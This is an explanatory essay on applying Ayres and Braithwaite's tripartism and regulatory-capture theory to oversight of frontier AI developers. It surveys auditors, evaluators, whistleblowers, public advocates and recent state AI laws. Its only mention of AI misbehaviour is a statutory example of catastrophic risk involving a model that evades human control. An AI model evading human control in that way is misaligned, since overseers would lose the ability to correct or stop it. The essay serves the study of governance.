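# Tripartism and empowered third parties in overseeing frontier AI developers

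## What tripartism is and who the third parties are

Tripartism is a way of regulating business in which public interest groups participate alongside the regulator and the regulated firm. Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, developed it around 1990 to address a problem with cooperative regulation. An inspector who deals with the same firm for years learns how it operates, and the two can agree on remedies that cost less and work better than those in the rulebook. But this long relationship also gives the firm many chances to win the inspector over.

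Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, illustrate the problem with a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky. Agencies were more likely to work without prosecutions when they oversaw few companies, those companies belonged to one industry, the same inspectors kept returning to them, and many of the inspectors had come from that industry. This could reflect trust, since parties who expect to meet again have a reason to keep their promises, but it could equally reflect regulators being lenient with their friends. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because the same conditions favour both. The usual defences against corruption are to rotate inspectors, narrow their discretion and give one agency many industries to oversee. These measures make collusion harder, but they also remove the long acquaintance on which cooperation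 depends. A regulator of frontier AI would face this dilemma acutely because it would oversee a handful of companies in one industry and would have to recruit from the few people who understand their systems.

### The theory and its three powers

Responsive regulation starts with persuasion and escalates to sanctions depending on how the firm behaves. Ayres and Braithwaite draw it as a pyramid. In *The regulatory state and beyond*, the regulation scholar Colin Scott gives Ireland's Consumer Protection Act of 2007 as a well-designed example. Under the Act, the regulator begins with advice and warnings, can move on to compliance notices, written undertakings, prohibition orders and fixed fines, and keeps criminal prosecution for last. When a firm complies, the regulator moves back down. Most cases should end near the base, provided firms believe the regulator can escalate. Some Australian agencies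 had enormous powers, such as the Reserve Bank's power to take over a bank, but hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite take this as a hint that having severe sanctions at the top of the pyramid makes gentle regulation possible, though they grant that the data did not measure how well those agencies did their job.

Regulators need discretion to decide when to escalate enforcement, and firms will try to influence how they use it. If a firm succeeds, the result is regulatory capture, in which the regulator serves the firms it regulates at the public's expense. Bribery is only one way this happens. Ayres and Braithwaite use game theory to model capture as a matter of degree, based on how much weight officials give the firm's interests alongside the public's, and in their model some forms of capture do good.

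Their remedy is a third player. A public interest group is a non-governmental body that claims to speak for the people whom the regulated activity affects, and Ayres and Braithwaite would give it three powers:

- access to all the information that the regulator has
- a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate
- the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute.

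Workplace safety is their simplest example. In a unionised workplace, an elected safety representative accompanies the government inspector, asks questions at the closing meeting, and receives the report and any later correspondence. If the inspector declines to prosecute or to shut down a dangerous machine, the representative has the same standing as the inspector to pursue the matter. Most Australian states had reformed their safety laws roughly along these lines by the time the book appeared.

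The group can act in its own interest. A union defends its own members, and Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that flour millers might be the best body to contest a cosy arrangement that keeps wheat prices high, because millers know the trade and pay those prices. But the group needs resources. Ayres and Braithwaite write that "tripartism will not work" where the weaker party has no power base and no information of its own, and they want the state to pay for technical advisers as well as grant rights. They propose tripartism only for carrying out rules that a legislature has already settled. In the earlier article version, *Tripartism* (1991), they call their case "purely theoretical" and ask others to find out in practice where it holds. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique, objects that they underrate the many subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence.

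### Frontier developers and what the laws require of them

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The newer American state laws define frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for assessing severe risks and responding when a model reaches a given threshold. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a model that evades human control. The Act requires a developer to describe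 its thresholds and safeguards but lets the developer decide where to set them.

The four most important laws all require developers to assess severe risks, disclose how they manage them and report serious incidents. The EU AI Act has imposed these duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires a published framework, whistleblower protection and incident reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires the same framework and transparency reports as California's law, but it shortens the incident deadline to 72 hours. Large developers must also register and send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from models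 they use internally, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 introduces registration and whistleblower rules on 1 January 2027, then makes the framework and a yearly independent audit compulsory on 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York do not require such an audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

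### Who the third parties are

A third party here means anyone who checks the developer, other than the state and the developer itself. The term is broader than "public interest group" because it includes professionals who work for a fee and employees who act alone.

Raters score and compare developers, mostly using information the companies publish. For example, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. A poor grade can embarrass a developer, but raters cannot require developers to answer their questions.

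Evaluators test models or the safeguards around them. METR, a Californian non-profit, measures what models can do on their own and has tested models for several leading developers. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access to its internal systems, can see much more than an outside evaluator like METR, which can examine what the developer agrees to show it. New York State is backing a new evaluator, a centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital. The Paypers reports that the centre will test advanced systems and help the state review developers' frameworks.

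An auditor compares a company's conduct with a written standard and signs a report on the result. The clearest example is in SB 315, which requires each large developer in Illinois to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can read unredacted documents and report where the developer has failed to comply with the statute, including its duty to follow its own framework, but cannot order a correction.

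Whistleblowers are insiders who pass on what they know. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company and then spoke publicly about its approach to safety. From January 2027, SB 315 protects employees in Illinois whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can take evidence of a catastrophic danger, or of a breach of the act, to state or federal authorities, and the developer may not retaliate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended such protection to California's governor. It also proposed safe harbours, or legal protection for outside evaluators who test models, which SB 315 does not include.

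Civil society groups come closest to what Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind. Encode, an advocacy group founded by young activists, campaigned for SB 53 in California. Such groups can lobby, publicise their findings and, like any member of the public in New York and Illinois, report suspected incidents to the state. Illinois requires officials to review incident reports from developers but only allows them to review those from the public.

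### Where the theory does not fit

Tripartism requires a regulator. The union representative can accompany an inspector and demand the inspector's files only because the state employs inspectors who keep useful files. The United States has no agency that licenses frontier AI. The closest equivalent is registration. In Illinois, no large developer may operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the Illinois General Assembly attached no safety test to it. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. For more serious violations, such as ignoring its own framework, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Those maximums are about 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and most of the companies in question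 are far larger. Because officials issue no licences, they cannot threaten to revoke one, which is the sanction at the top of the enforcement pyramid.

As a result, each of the three powers is weaker. Access to the regulator's information is less useful when the regulator knows little. In Illinois the auditor reads the unredacted documents, while the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General receive a report from which the developer may have removed trade secrets and security details. Third parties also can't get most of what the state does hold, because the act exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from the Freedom of Information Act. A seat at the negotiating table is of little use where the developer writes its framework alone. The right to enforce belongs to the Attorney General, and the act creates no private right of action.

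New York is moving closer to having the full regulator that tripartism assumes. Its new office for the RAISE Act, known as DIGIT, is part of the Department of Financial Services and can make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The European Union has a full regulator, the Commission's AI Office. A public interest group there could monitor the regulator, as tripartism proposes.

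Elsewhere third parties often do the state's work. The Illinois auditor checks compliance as an inspector would, and evaluators run tests that no American regulator requires. Scott describes a similar position in Britain, where the prisons inspectorate, the ombudsman and the National Audit Office could not punish the public bodies they oversaw, so they gave advice, then warnings, and finally took their findings to the press. He does not offer this as a model. Publicity works only on organisations that fear it, and only if the media cover the story. Raters, evaluators and campaigners in AI also rely on publicity, mostly without the official status that gave the British inspectors access.

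Having an auditor stand in for the regulator also changes the effect of capture. In the original scheme, a third party still monitors a captured regulator. But if a developer captures the auditor, no other private body has a right under SB 315 to see the unredacted documents.

The table compares the five kinds of third party on the three powers. It also covers money and protection, because the powers are hard to use without them. The legal entries follow SB 315, including duties that start in 2027 and 2028.

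| Third party | Information | Seat in negotiations | Power to enforce | Money | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | What developers publish or volunteer | None | None; can publish grades | Mostly donations | No special protection |
| Evaluator | What the developer agrees to show | With the developer, over access; none with the regulator | None; can publish if the contract allows | Donations, fees or public funds | Whatever the contract gives; no statutory safe harbour |
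| Auditor | Unredacted documents, under the developer's security rules | None | None; reports deviations | The developer pays, whatever the result | Payment may not depend on the findings |
| Whistleblower | What the employee learns at work | None | None; can inform state and federal authorities | No reward | Ban on retaliation, for employees who handle safety risks |
| Civil society group | Published documents; most state filings are exempt from disclosure | None | None; can report a suspected incident | Mostly donations; no public funding | No special protection |

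## How a third party can prevent regulatory capture, and how the idea can fail

Ayres and Braithwaite defend tripartism with two separate arguments. In the first, they treat firms and officials as players who calculate their own advantage, and ask what a third player would change. The second is about unequal power and draws on republican political theory, which holds that citizens should take an active part in government beyond voting.

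### The compliance game

The game theory builds on a model of pollution control by the political scientist John Scholz. A firm emits sulphur. It can comply with the purpose of the rules or evade them, while the agency can enforce flexibly, overlooking technical breaches, or insist on every rule. These are the payoffs in Scholz's example, which *Responsive Regulation* reprints:

| | Agency enforces flexibly | Agency enforces strictly |
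|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

When both sides cooperate, the firm uses a cleaning method that is cheaper than the one in the rulebook, and the agency accepts it. But each side can gain in the short run by breaking the arrangement. Whatever the other side does, the firm saves $1 million by evading, and the agency gets another 25 tons removed by being strict. For example, the agency could let the firm pay for the new method and then demand the scrubber that the rules require as well. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if both follow these incentives, they end up with 75 tons removed and a bill of $3 million, which is worse for each than cooperation.

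Repeated dealings offer a way out. Suppose each side plays tit for tat, which means starting with cooperation and then copying the other side's last move. Evasion today then brings strict enforcement tomorrow. Whether this threat is enough depends on δ, the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It is lower when interest rates are high or when the parties may not meet again. *Tripartism* gives two conditions for stable cooperation:

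δ > (T − R) / (T − P) and δ > (T − R) / (R − S)

Here T is a player's payoff from exploiting a cooperative opponent, R from mutual cooperation, P from mutual hostility and S from being exploited. With Scholz's figures, both fractions equal one half for both the firm and the agency. Cooperation can therefore last if the next round counts for more than half as much as the present one. This is more likely when the same inspector keeps coming back.

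Repeated dealings help corrupt bargains in the same way. The firm can repeatedly reward the official for lowering standards, and the two can sound each other out slowly before either risks much. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this with police corruption. Investigators look for it in squads that deal regularly with the same gambling or prostitution businesses, and are less likely to find it among officers who deal with burglars.

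### Three kinds of capture

In Ayres and Braithwaite's model of capture, α is the weight that the agency gives to the firm's payoff. It runs from 0 for an independent agency to 1 for an agency that wants only what the firm wants:

captured agency's payoff = α × firm's payoff + (1 − α) × agency's original payoff

As α rises, the agency gains less from being strict with a cooperative firm, but it also minds less when the firm cheats. Depending on where the two sides start, this can lead to three results:

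- Inefficient capture begins with both sides cooperating. The firm starts to evade and the agency lets it. In Scholz's example, the firm saves $1 million and the public loses 50 tons of sulphur removal.
- Zero-sum capture begins with both sides hostile. The firm continues to evade, but the agency stops being strict. The firm saves $2 million and the public loses 25 tons.
- Efficient capture also begins with both sides hostile, but it ends with both cooperating. The firm saves $1 million and the agency removes 25 more tons.

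The name "zero-sum" reflects uncertainty about whether society gains or loses overall. With these figures, it loses if removing a ton of sulphur is worth more than $80,000. Ayres and Braithwaite expect society to lose in many real cases. Whether or not it does, they object that cheats gain an advantage over firms that obey the law.

Efficient capture does good because the agency originally counted only sulphur, and the firm's costs are also costs to society. At α = 0.5 the agency gives both equal weight and so maximises the total. It stops wanting to exploit a cooperative firm at a lower α, just above (T − R) / (T − S). This fraction is always below one half because the game assumes that mutual cooperation yields more in total than one side exploiting the other.

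But the firm would rather have an agency that tolerates cheating, which an agency does once α passes (P − S) / (T − S). In Scholz's example, if 25 tons are worth $1 million, so that the two sides' payoffs are symmetrical, both thresholds are one third. An agency sympathetic enough to stop exploiting a cooperative firm would then also let the firm cheat. Ayres and Braithwaite propose a professional culture in which colleagues disapprove of officials who are unreasonable and officials who sell out. They believe that selling out is the bigger problem in practice. A third of the 96 Australian agencies in Braithwaite's study with Grabosky had not prosecuted anyone in three years.

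Useful and harmful closeness between a regulator and the companies it oversees are hard to tell apart from outside. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) describes both at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air safety regulator. Since 1975 the FAA has waived penalties for airlines and staff who report their own safety problems, and one researcher estimated that there had been about 900,000 reports. Yet in 2007 many Southwest Airlines planes breached a safety directive, and some had fatigue cracks. An FAA inspector had apparently warned of the cracks in 2003, but nothing happened because a more senior inspector was close to the airline's management. FAA staff also told Southwest about inspections in advance. Reiss concludes that collaboration and capture differ only in degree, or in how people judge the results afterwards.

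The FAA's reporting scheme also poses a problem for tripartism. Airlines used the scheme more after the agency guaranteed in 2001 that it would not release the reports to third parties under the Freedom of Information Act. Giving a public interest group access to everything might have discouraged some of those reports. But a group with access to the Southwest file could have asked why nobody had acted on the inspector's warning.

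### What a group with the power to punish changes

Under tripartism, a lenient agency is not enough to protect a firm that cheats, because any group with standing can go to court and seek the penalty that the agency should have sought. The group can also pressure officials who fail to punish, for instance by criticising them to their superiors. The firm therefore has to win over the agency and every group that could act. This makes capture harder without increasing the gain from cheating, so Ayres and Braithwaite expect firms to attempt harmful capture less often.

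An illustrative example, with invented numbers, makes clear what each power contributes. Suppose evasion is worth 100 to the firm and winning over the agency costs 30. With no third party, the firm gains 70. Now add a group that exposes the deal with probability p, which costs the firm 200. The firm's expected gain becomes:

100 − 30 − 200p

At p = 0.1 the firm still gains 50. At p = 0.5 it loses 30. Capture stops paying when p reaches 0.35.

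The group needs information to keep p high and standing to keep the firm's loss high. If it cannot see the inspection reports or the correspondence, p falls towards zero and the firm's gain returns to 70. If it can only publish its findings, and the firm loses 20 from bad publicity, capture is still worth 60 to the firm at p = 0.5 and 50 if exposure is certain. Publicity alone might be enough against a firm with a valuable reputation, but the group cannot be sure how large the penalty will be.

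Suppose exposure plays no part and the firm can buy each watchdog's silence for 15. With four watchdogs, it spends 30 on the agency and 60 on the watchdogs, and gains 10. With five, it spends 105 in total and loses 5. The number of watchdogs matters only if each can act alone. If the state admits one group and gives only that group the right to sue, the firm has one watchdog to buy and gains 55.

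Ayres and Braithwaite's simplest version of tripartism admits only one group, to keep negotiations quick and coherent. To guard against that group's failure, they rely on contestability, which means that a rival group can replace a representative that has been captured or has stopped doing its job. They borrow the idea from an economic theory in which a few sellers keep their prices low for fear of attracting new competitors. A firm that bribed the current representative would then have to bribe the challengers too, and with perfect contestability there would be no end to the bribes. Some challengers may also refuse any bribe. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner, whom they think a company would be foolish to try to bribe.

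Contestability requires information to reach people outside the negotiating room. At the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, which one of *Tripartism*'s two authors once headed, representatives on government committees had to report back. Few consumers read the reports, but former committee members and other interested people read enough of them to force out a representative occasionally. The Federation also declined some seats on committees that wrote product standards but asked for drafts and minutes so it could step in later. The paper cites this as an example of contestability, against the political scientist Ross Cheit's view that actual participation is what matters. The evidence is an insider's recollection, and the economic theory of contestability has a poor record in economics. Several studies of American airlines found that the mere possibility of new competitors did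 not have the effects the theory predicted.

Replacing a watchdog would be even harder in frontier AI, because a rival evaluator needs scarce technical staff and usually the developer's permission to examine the system. If the developer can choose which rivals get access, the threat of replacement might push evaluators to be more lenient instead of stricter.

### The argument from empowerment

The game leaves out several reasons why regulation fails. Officials may go easy on a firm because they dislike conflict, even if nobody has lobbied them. Firms may break rules because they are badly managed or don't know what the rules require. The game also gives the agency and the firm equal power, which Ayres and Braithwaite consider unrealistic. The costs of regulation usually fall on a few organised companies, while the benefits go to many unorganised people. Voters can get a law passed and still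 lose when officials and companies work out how to apply it.

A simple bargain illustrates the imbalance. Suppose the law requires 100 units of safety effort, the agency asks for 100, and the firm offers 70. If they split the difference, they settle on 85. If a group with equal bargaining power then joins and asks for 120, the average rises to about 97, which is closer to what the legislature wanted. A group could overshoot, but Ayres and Braithwaite think this unlikely because it would have to match the firm's power and start more than twice as far above the law as the firm starts below it. The argument depends on the law reflecting the democratic will, which they acknowledge is an idealisation.

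They also value participation for its own sake, since people who bear a risk should have a say in how others distribute it. Not everyone has to attend meetings. It is enough for a few workers to stand for election as safety representative and a few others to read the inspection report on the noticeboard and complain if they dislike it.

On this account, power also encourages trust. An employer has little reason to build a relationship with an ordinary worker but good reason to build one with a safety representative who can stop production. An agency official can also impose a penalty and stay on good terms with the firm by pointing out that the group would otherwise take the matter to court. The group may also notice what inspectors miss. If a nursing home promises to stop serving cold food, the residents can check every day, while the inspector returns once a year.

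Ayres and Braithwaite's best evidence comes from Joseph Rees's study of an American workplace safety programme in which committees of managers and workers took over routine inspection. According to the programme's designers, enforcing the official rules could prevent only 40 to 60 percent of injuries that led to lost working time. The committees could deal with other hazards too, and they usually agreed quickly on a practical solution. But when they disagreed, managers sometimes announced what the rules required without giving reasons, and the workers, who were still under their employer's power, deferred.

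### Self-interested and zealous groups

Much of this depends on what the groups want. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* concludes that the proposals are unlikely to make regulation more responsive to the general welfare, because interest groups have too many ways to steer it. Ayres and Braithwaite can reply that they never expected selfless groups, and that a judge still has to decide whether the firm broke the law. This answers the objection only where a group's interest matches the purpose of the statute, as a union's does with a safety law. Their game theory can't show how often the two match, because it assumes that each group has the same payoffs as an honest agency.

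A sincere group might also do harm by punishing firms that cooperate. Having several watchdogs makes them harder to corrupt, but it also increases this danger, since any one of them can end a cooperative arrangement by suing. Campaigners may prefer losing a dramatic fight to accepting a dull settlement, and an environmental group that thrives on conflict may lose donations if it becomes conciliatory. Scholz found some support for this worry when he compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states. Enforcement prevented injuries more effectively where inspectors concentrated on the worst firms, and less effectively where workers were more involved.

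Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that Scholz's result counts against them. He measured involvement by the number of complaints per worker, and poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. A right to complain is also far weaker than a seat in negotiations. They argue that exclusion makes groups zealous. In a single round of Scholz's game, strict enforcement removes 25 more tons whether or not the firm cooperates, so a group that cannot tell whether the firm is cooperating will always prefer it. A group can reward cooperation only if it can recognise it, and has a reason to reward it only if the group expects to be included next time.

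This reply is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. *Tripartism* bases its claim that powerful groups act with restraint largely on one author's four years of watching Australian union leaders on an economic advisory council. If the reply is right, Illinois has created the conditions for zealotry among outside groups, because its AI law withholds most safety filings from them and gives them no right to sue. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude from the workplace studies, however, that weak, disorganised or apathetic groups are a bigger practical problem than zealous ones.

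### The narrow conditions for collaboration

In *Empowering stakeholders; limits on collaboration as the basis for flexible regulation*, the legal scholar Mark Seidenfeld examines three American attempts to share regulatory power: rules that agencies negotiated with interested groups, lawsuits in which citizens sought penalties for violations, and Project XL, an Environmental Protection Agency programme that offered individual facilities more flexible requirements. Seidenfeld considers a process truly collaborative only if participants seek real consensus instead of an advantage in a larger fight, and if every significantly affected group is represented. He finds that none of the three met both conditions, although other commentators praised them all.

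He expects collaboration to be stable and constructive only under these conditions:

- The issues are local.
- The interest groups form a community and are willing to cooperate.
- Representatives are accountable to the people they speak for.
- Mainstream groups can exclude fringe groups that have reasons to sabotage the process.

Frontier AI fits the conditions for tripartism poorly. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers people far from the company's offices, so the affected public is not a local community. Groups funded by donations may have no members who can vote out their leaders. The need for a cooperative community is easier to meet, since only a few companies build these models and the same specialists deal with those companies repeatedly.

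Tripartism is less exposed to this criticism than schemes in which everyone writes the rules together. Ayres and Braithwaite confine it to applying settled law, and a group with the right to sue does not need the firm's agreement. But Seidenfeld's condition about fringe groups conflicts with contestability. If established groups can shut out fringe groups, they can also shut out the rivals who are supposed to replace them when they become lenient. The role's designer would have to give the power of exclusion to someone other than the current representatives, and the obvious candidate is the state, which the group is supposed to watch.

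### Capturing the third party

Contestability also fails if a developer can influence all the potential watchdogs at once. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in government, research and civil society in January and February 2024. They asked how the industry influences the regulation of general-purpose AI. Four channels came up most often:

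| Channel | Interviews | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems, measurements and kinds of rule policymakers consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies and trade associations lobby legislators |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies direct research agendas or promote particular researchers |
| Information management | 9 | Companies choose what to disclose and when |

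Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. The majority feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. These are the impressions of a small sample that included no current employees of the developers. The interviews also took place when the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI, which is probably why the interviewees said much more about the content of rules than about enforcement, the stage that tripartism covers.

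Even so, the theory does not fully account for these channels. A group can expose a secret deal between a firm and an official, but agenda-setting often happens in public and breaks no law. Academic capture also affects third parties, because they recruit from among the researchers companies fund. Wei and colleagues also list private auditors and standards bodies as possible targets of capture, and give the example of a company whose close relationship with its auditors makes the audits ineffective.

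Adding watchdogs may then no longer raise the price of capture. In the earlier example, a firm gains 100 from evasion and pays 30 to win over the agency. If it can make every watchdog more sympathetic by funding a single research programme for 40, it nets 30 whether there are five watchdogs or fifty. Wei and colleagues recommend funding that does not come from industry, better access to computing and data for academics, and more technical expertise in government and civil society. Separate sources of money and expertise would make it harder for a developer to influence all the watchdogs with one payment.

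## Choosing who represents the public

The theory of tripartism assumes that a public interest group exists and is ready to take part in oversight. This is reasonable in a factory, where the workers face the danger and often already have a union. Frontier AI affects far more people, and they want different things. Whoever designs the role has to decide whose interests it should serve and how to select a representative.

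### Whose interests count

Eight groups have a plausible claim to be heard:

| Interest | Who could speak for it | Does an existing body do so? |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed to catastrophic risk | Safety non-profits | Partly. Groups such as Encode campaign on the issue, but the public did not choose them |
| Users | Consumer organisations | Yes, though few can assess a frontier model |
| Children | Children's charities, parents' and youth groups | Yes, mostly on harms from particular products |
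| Workers | Unions | Yes, with elected leaders, but many workers do not belong to one |
| Creators | Writers' and artists' associations | Yes, mostly on copyright and pay |
| Downstream businesses | Trade associations | Yes, but their members may depend on a developer as a supplier, or the developer may be a member |
| Other countries | Their governments and non-profits | Governments do so in diplomacy, but not before an American state regulator |
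| Future people | A public office with a long-term mandate, or non-profits | Some non-profits claim to, but future people cannot remove a bad representative |

A committee with a seat for each of these groups would disagree about most things. The law that the representative helps apply can narrow the list. Illinois's SB 315, for example, deals with catastrophic risk. An illustrator whose work a developer used without payment may have a good claim, but a representative could not use the act to enforce it. Under a law like this, the seat should go to someone who represents people exposed to catastrophic risk.

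This interest is also hard to organise, because almost everyone shares it and few people think about it day to day, though that may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* describes case studies by the political scientist Gunnar Trumbull, who argues that people with widely shared interests organise far more often than capture theory predicts, and that these interests gain influence because people regard them as legitimate. But many of Trumbull's cases involve groups of consumers, who notice when a price rises or a product fails. A disaster that has not happened yet gives people no similar reason to join a group.

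### Four ways to fill the seat

The state could create a proxy advocate, a government office that represents consumers before a regulator. It could instead certify a non-profit, hold elections, rotate the role among groups, or draw a panel of citizens at random. Each method offers a different reason to trust the representative.

| Method | Legitimacy | Expertise | Independence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
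| Proxy advocate | A legislature creates the office and names the people it serves | Permanent paid staff | Separate from the regulator, but politicians control its budget and appointments | Politicians leave the top job empty, cut the budget or merge the office into the regulator |
| Certified non-profit | Members, a record of work and published criteria | Its own specialists, if it can afford them | Limits on industry money | One group dominates, or the regulator certifies only groups it likes |
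| Elected or rotating group | Votes or fixed terms | Uneven, and partly lost at each change | Representatives answer to voters, or leave before they get too close to the firm | Few people vote and an organised faction wins, or newcomers face a firm's experienced staff |
| Random panel | Its members resemble the public | Briefings from experts | Members have no donors or careers in the field to protect | The organiser narrows the question, or the panel disbands before anyone acts on its advice |

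Elections are the least suitable way to choose the public's representatives in overseeing frontier AI. A union can hold a vote among the workers in a plant, but everyone is exposed to a catastrophic risk, so the electorate would have to be the whole population, which already elects the government.

### Advocates inside government

American states have the longest experience with proxy advocates, mainly in setting prices for electricity and other utilities. Stein (2012), in *Perilous Proxies*, describes a proxy advocate as an agency that the government creates to influence another agency's decisions. The advocate can put evidence and arguments on the regulator's record and challenge a decision during the proceeding or on appeal. It openly takes the consumers' side, unlike an ombudsman, who helps people deal with the bureaucracy. It does not enforce the law, so it would lack the power to prosecute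 that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to give a public interest group.

Stein concluded that state advocates were more successful in rate cases than federal ones. State offices did better when they were independent of political influence. Independence seemed to make federal advocates worse at representing consumers, while accountability to consumers, rather than to the whole electorate, made them better. The federal evidence is weak because the federal advocates of the 1970s were few and short-lived. Rate cases also produce a price, which gives some measure of whether the advocate helped, but a dispute over where a developer should set its safety thresholds has no comparable measure.

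Even an established office can be at risk of abolition. Texas's Office of Public Insurance Counsel represents insurance consumers and can formally object to insurers' proposals and intervene as a party in rate hearings. In 2008 the staff of the commission that reviews Texas agencies recommended abolishing the office and moving its work into the insurance department. The consumers' advocate would then have worked for the regulator whose decisions it was supposed to challenge. The commission declined to adopt the recommendation (Claims Journal, 2008).

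A proxy advocate representing the public on frontier AI would need a proceeding to take part in. New York's new office can make rules, so an advocate there could contest draft rules and supply evidence. In Illinois, the developer writes its safety framework alone, so an advocate would have little to intervene in.

### Evidence from insurance

*Preventing Capture Through Consumer Empowerment Programs* (2014), by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz, provides the most direct comparison of government advocates with outside groups. Schwarcz distinguishes proxy advocacy by government offices from tripartite programmes, which strengthen groups outside government by, for example, giving them places on advisory panels or repaying their costs. He studied the Texas office and two tripartite programmes, one in California and one at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which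 American state insurance regulators coordinate.

California's programme lets members of the public challenge insurers' proposed rates under Proposition 103, a law that voters approved. One organisation, Consumer Watchdog, did much of this work, contesting individual rate filings and taking part in a dispute over car insurance priced by distance driven. *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the book edited by Carpenter and Moss that contains Schwarcz's study, also discusses the group's dominance and excessive intervention. In 2012, after lawmakers raised the same concern, the state's insurance commissioner appointed an adviser to help other groups take part. In a brief, ICLE, a think tank critical of the programme, counts only four organisations and a few individuals that the state's insurance department has found eligible for payment since 2013. Few rivals entered even though they were free to,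 so making the role contestable takes more than allowing others to enter.

Letting the regulator decide who qualifies is also a problem. The Daily Journal opinion piece *How California's insurance chief is quieting consumers to boost industry profits* accuses a later commissioner of trying to end the system after years of disagreements with consumer groups. This is one side's account of a continuing fight, but any regulator that controls admission will face the same suspicion when it excludes a critic.

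The NAIC programme lets consumer representatives speak at the regulators' meetings but gives them no power to challenge a rate. It began in 1992 and pays some representatives' travel costs. It had 34 representatives in 2019 and has 43 this year, 23 of whom receive funding (NAIC, 2026). Schwarcz's chapter examines their influence on health insurance and finds their role ambiguous.

Birny Birnbaum, the best-known member of the NAIC's consumer programme, was once chief economist at the Texas insurance regulator. He complained that more than a thousand industry representatives, many of them former regulators, worked on the NAIC's meetings, while the consumer programme had a budget of $120,000 (PropertyCasualty360, 2009). He gave up his role as a consumer representative in 2024 (ThinkAdvisor, *Birny Birnbaum Gives Up NAIC Consumer Rep Role*, 2024). He said that regulators "sort of listen" to him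 but that the industry has much more influence (InsuranceNewsNet, *Longtime consumer advocate Birny Birnbaum to retire from NAIC duties*).

A representative also gains little from attending meetings if regulators make the decisions elsewhere. *NAIC regulators field complaints about transparency, closed meetings* (Hilton, 2026) reports that regulators, insurers and consumer representatives were arguing in March 2026 over how much the NAIC should discuss in private. Consumer advocates had already criticised how the association produced its 2023 bulletin on insurers' use of AI. Hilton's *Regulators defend close relationships with industry* presents that process as an example of a relationship with industry that some critics find too cosy.

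Schwarcz nevertheless saw considerable potential in several of these programmes. In *The Possibility of Preventing Capture* (2013), their introduction to that part of the book, the editors Moss and Carpenter report his conclusion that the two most successful forms could work especially well together. They also report his conditions for success, which are that the representatives have unity of purpose and focus and that their organisations have legitimacy and expertise. His conclusions come from case studies in a single industry. Schwarcz had also been a funded NAIC representative, so he knew that programme from the inside but had a stake in it.

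His first condition counts against a panel that covers all eight interests in the table above. His second is hard to meet in AI because a group with many members may lack anyone who can read a model evaluation, while a group of specialists may have no wider membership. A state could pair a proxy advocate, whose permanent technical staff could analyse the files, with outside groups that have their own right to act and could step in if the advocate's office became timid or a governor left it without a director.

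### Citizens' panels and company boards

AI developers have tried asking the public directly. Anthropic recruited 1,000 people in the United States to propose and vote on rules for the "constitution" of its Claude models, a written set of principles for how the models should behave. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) discuss this exercise alongside Meta's citizen assemblies and OpenAI's grants for research on democratic processes. They doubt that programmes under a company's control will disperse power, because the company usually decides which questions to ask and whether the answers are feasible. Interviews with people who work in AI also suggest that companies prefer quick consultations on narrow topics to involving the public in setting the agenda.

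Anthropic's design involved a thousand people, who can express a much wider range of views than a board of experts. But people outside the United States had no vote, although they use the same models. Participants also wrote rules for a chatbot's behaviour rather than checking whether the company followed its safety framework.

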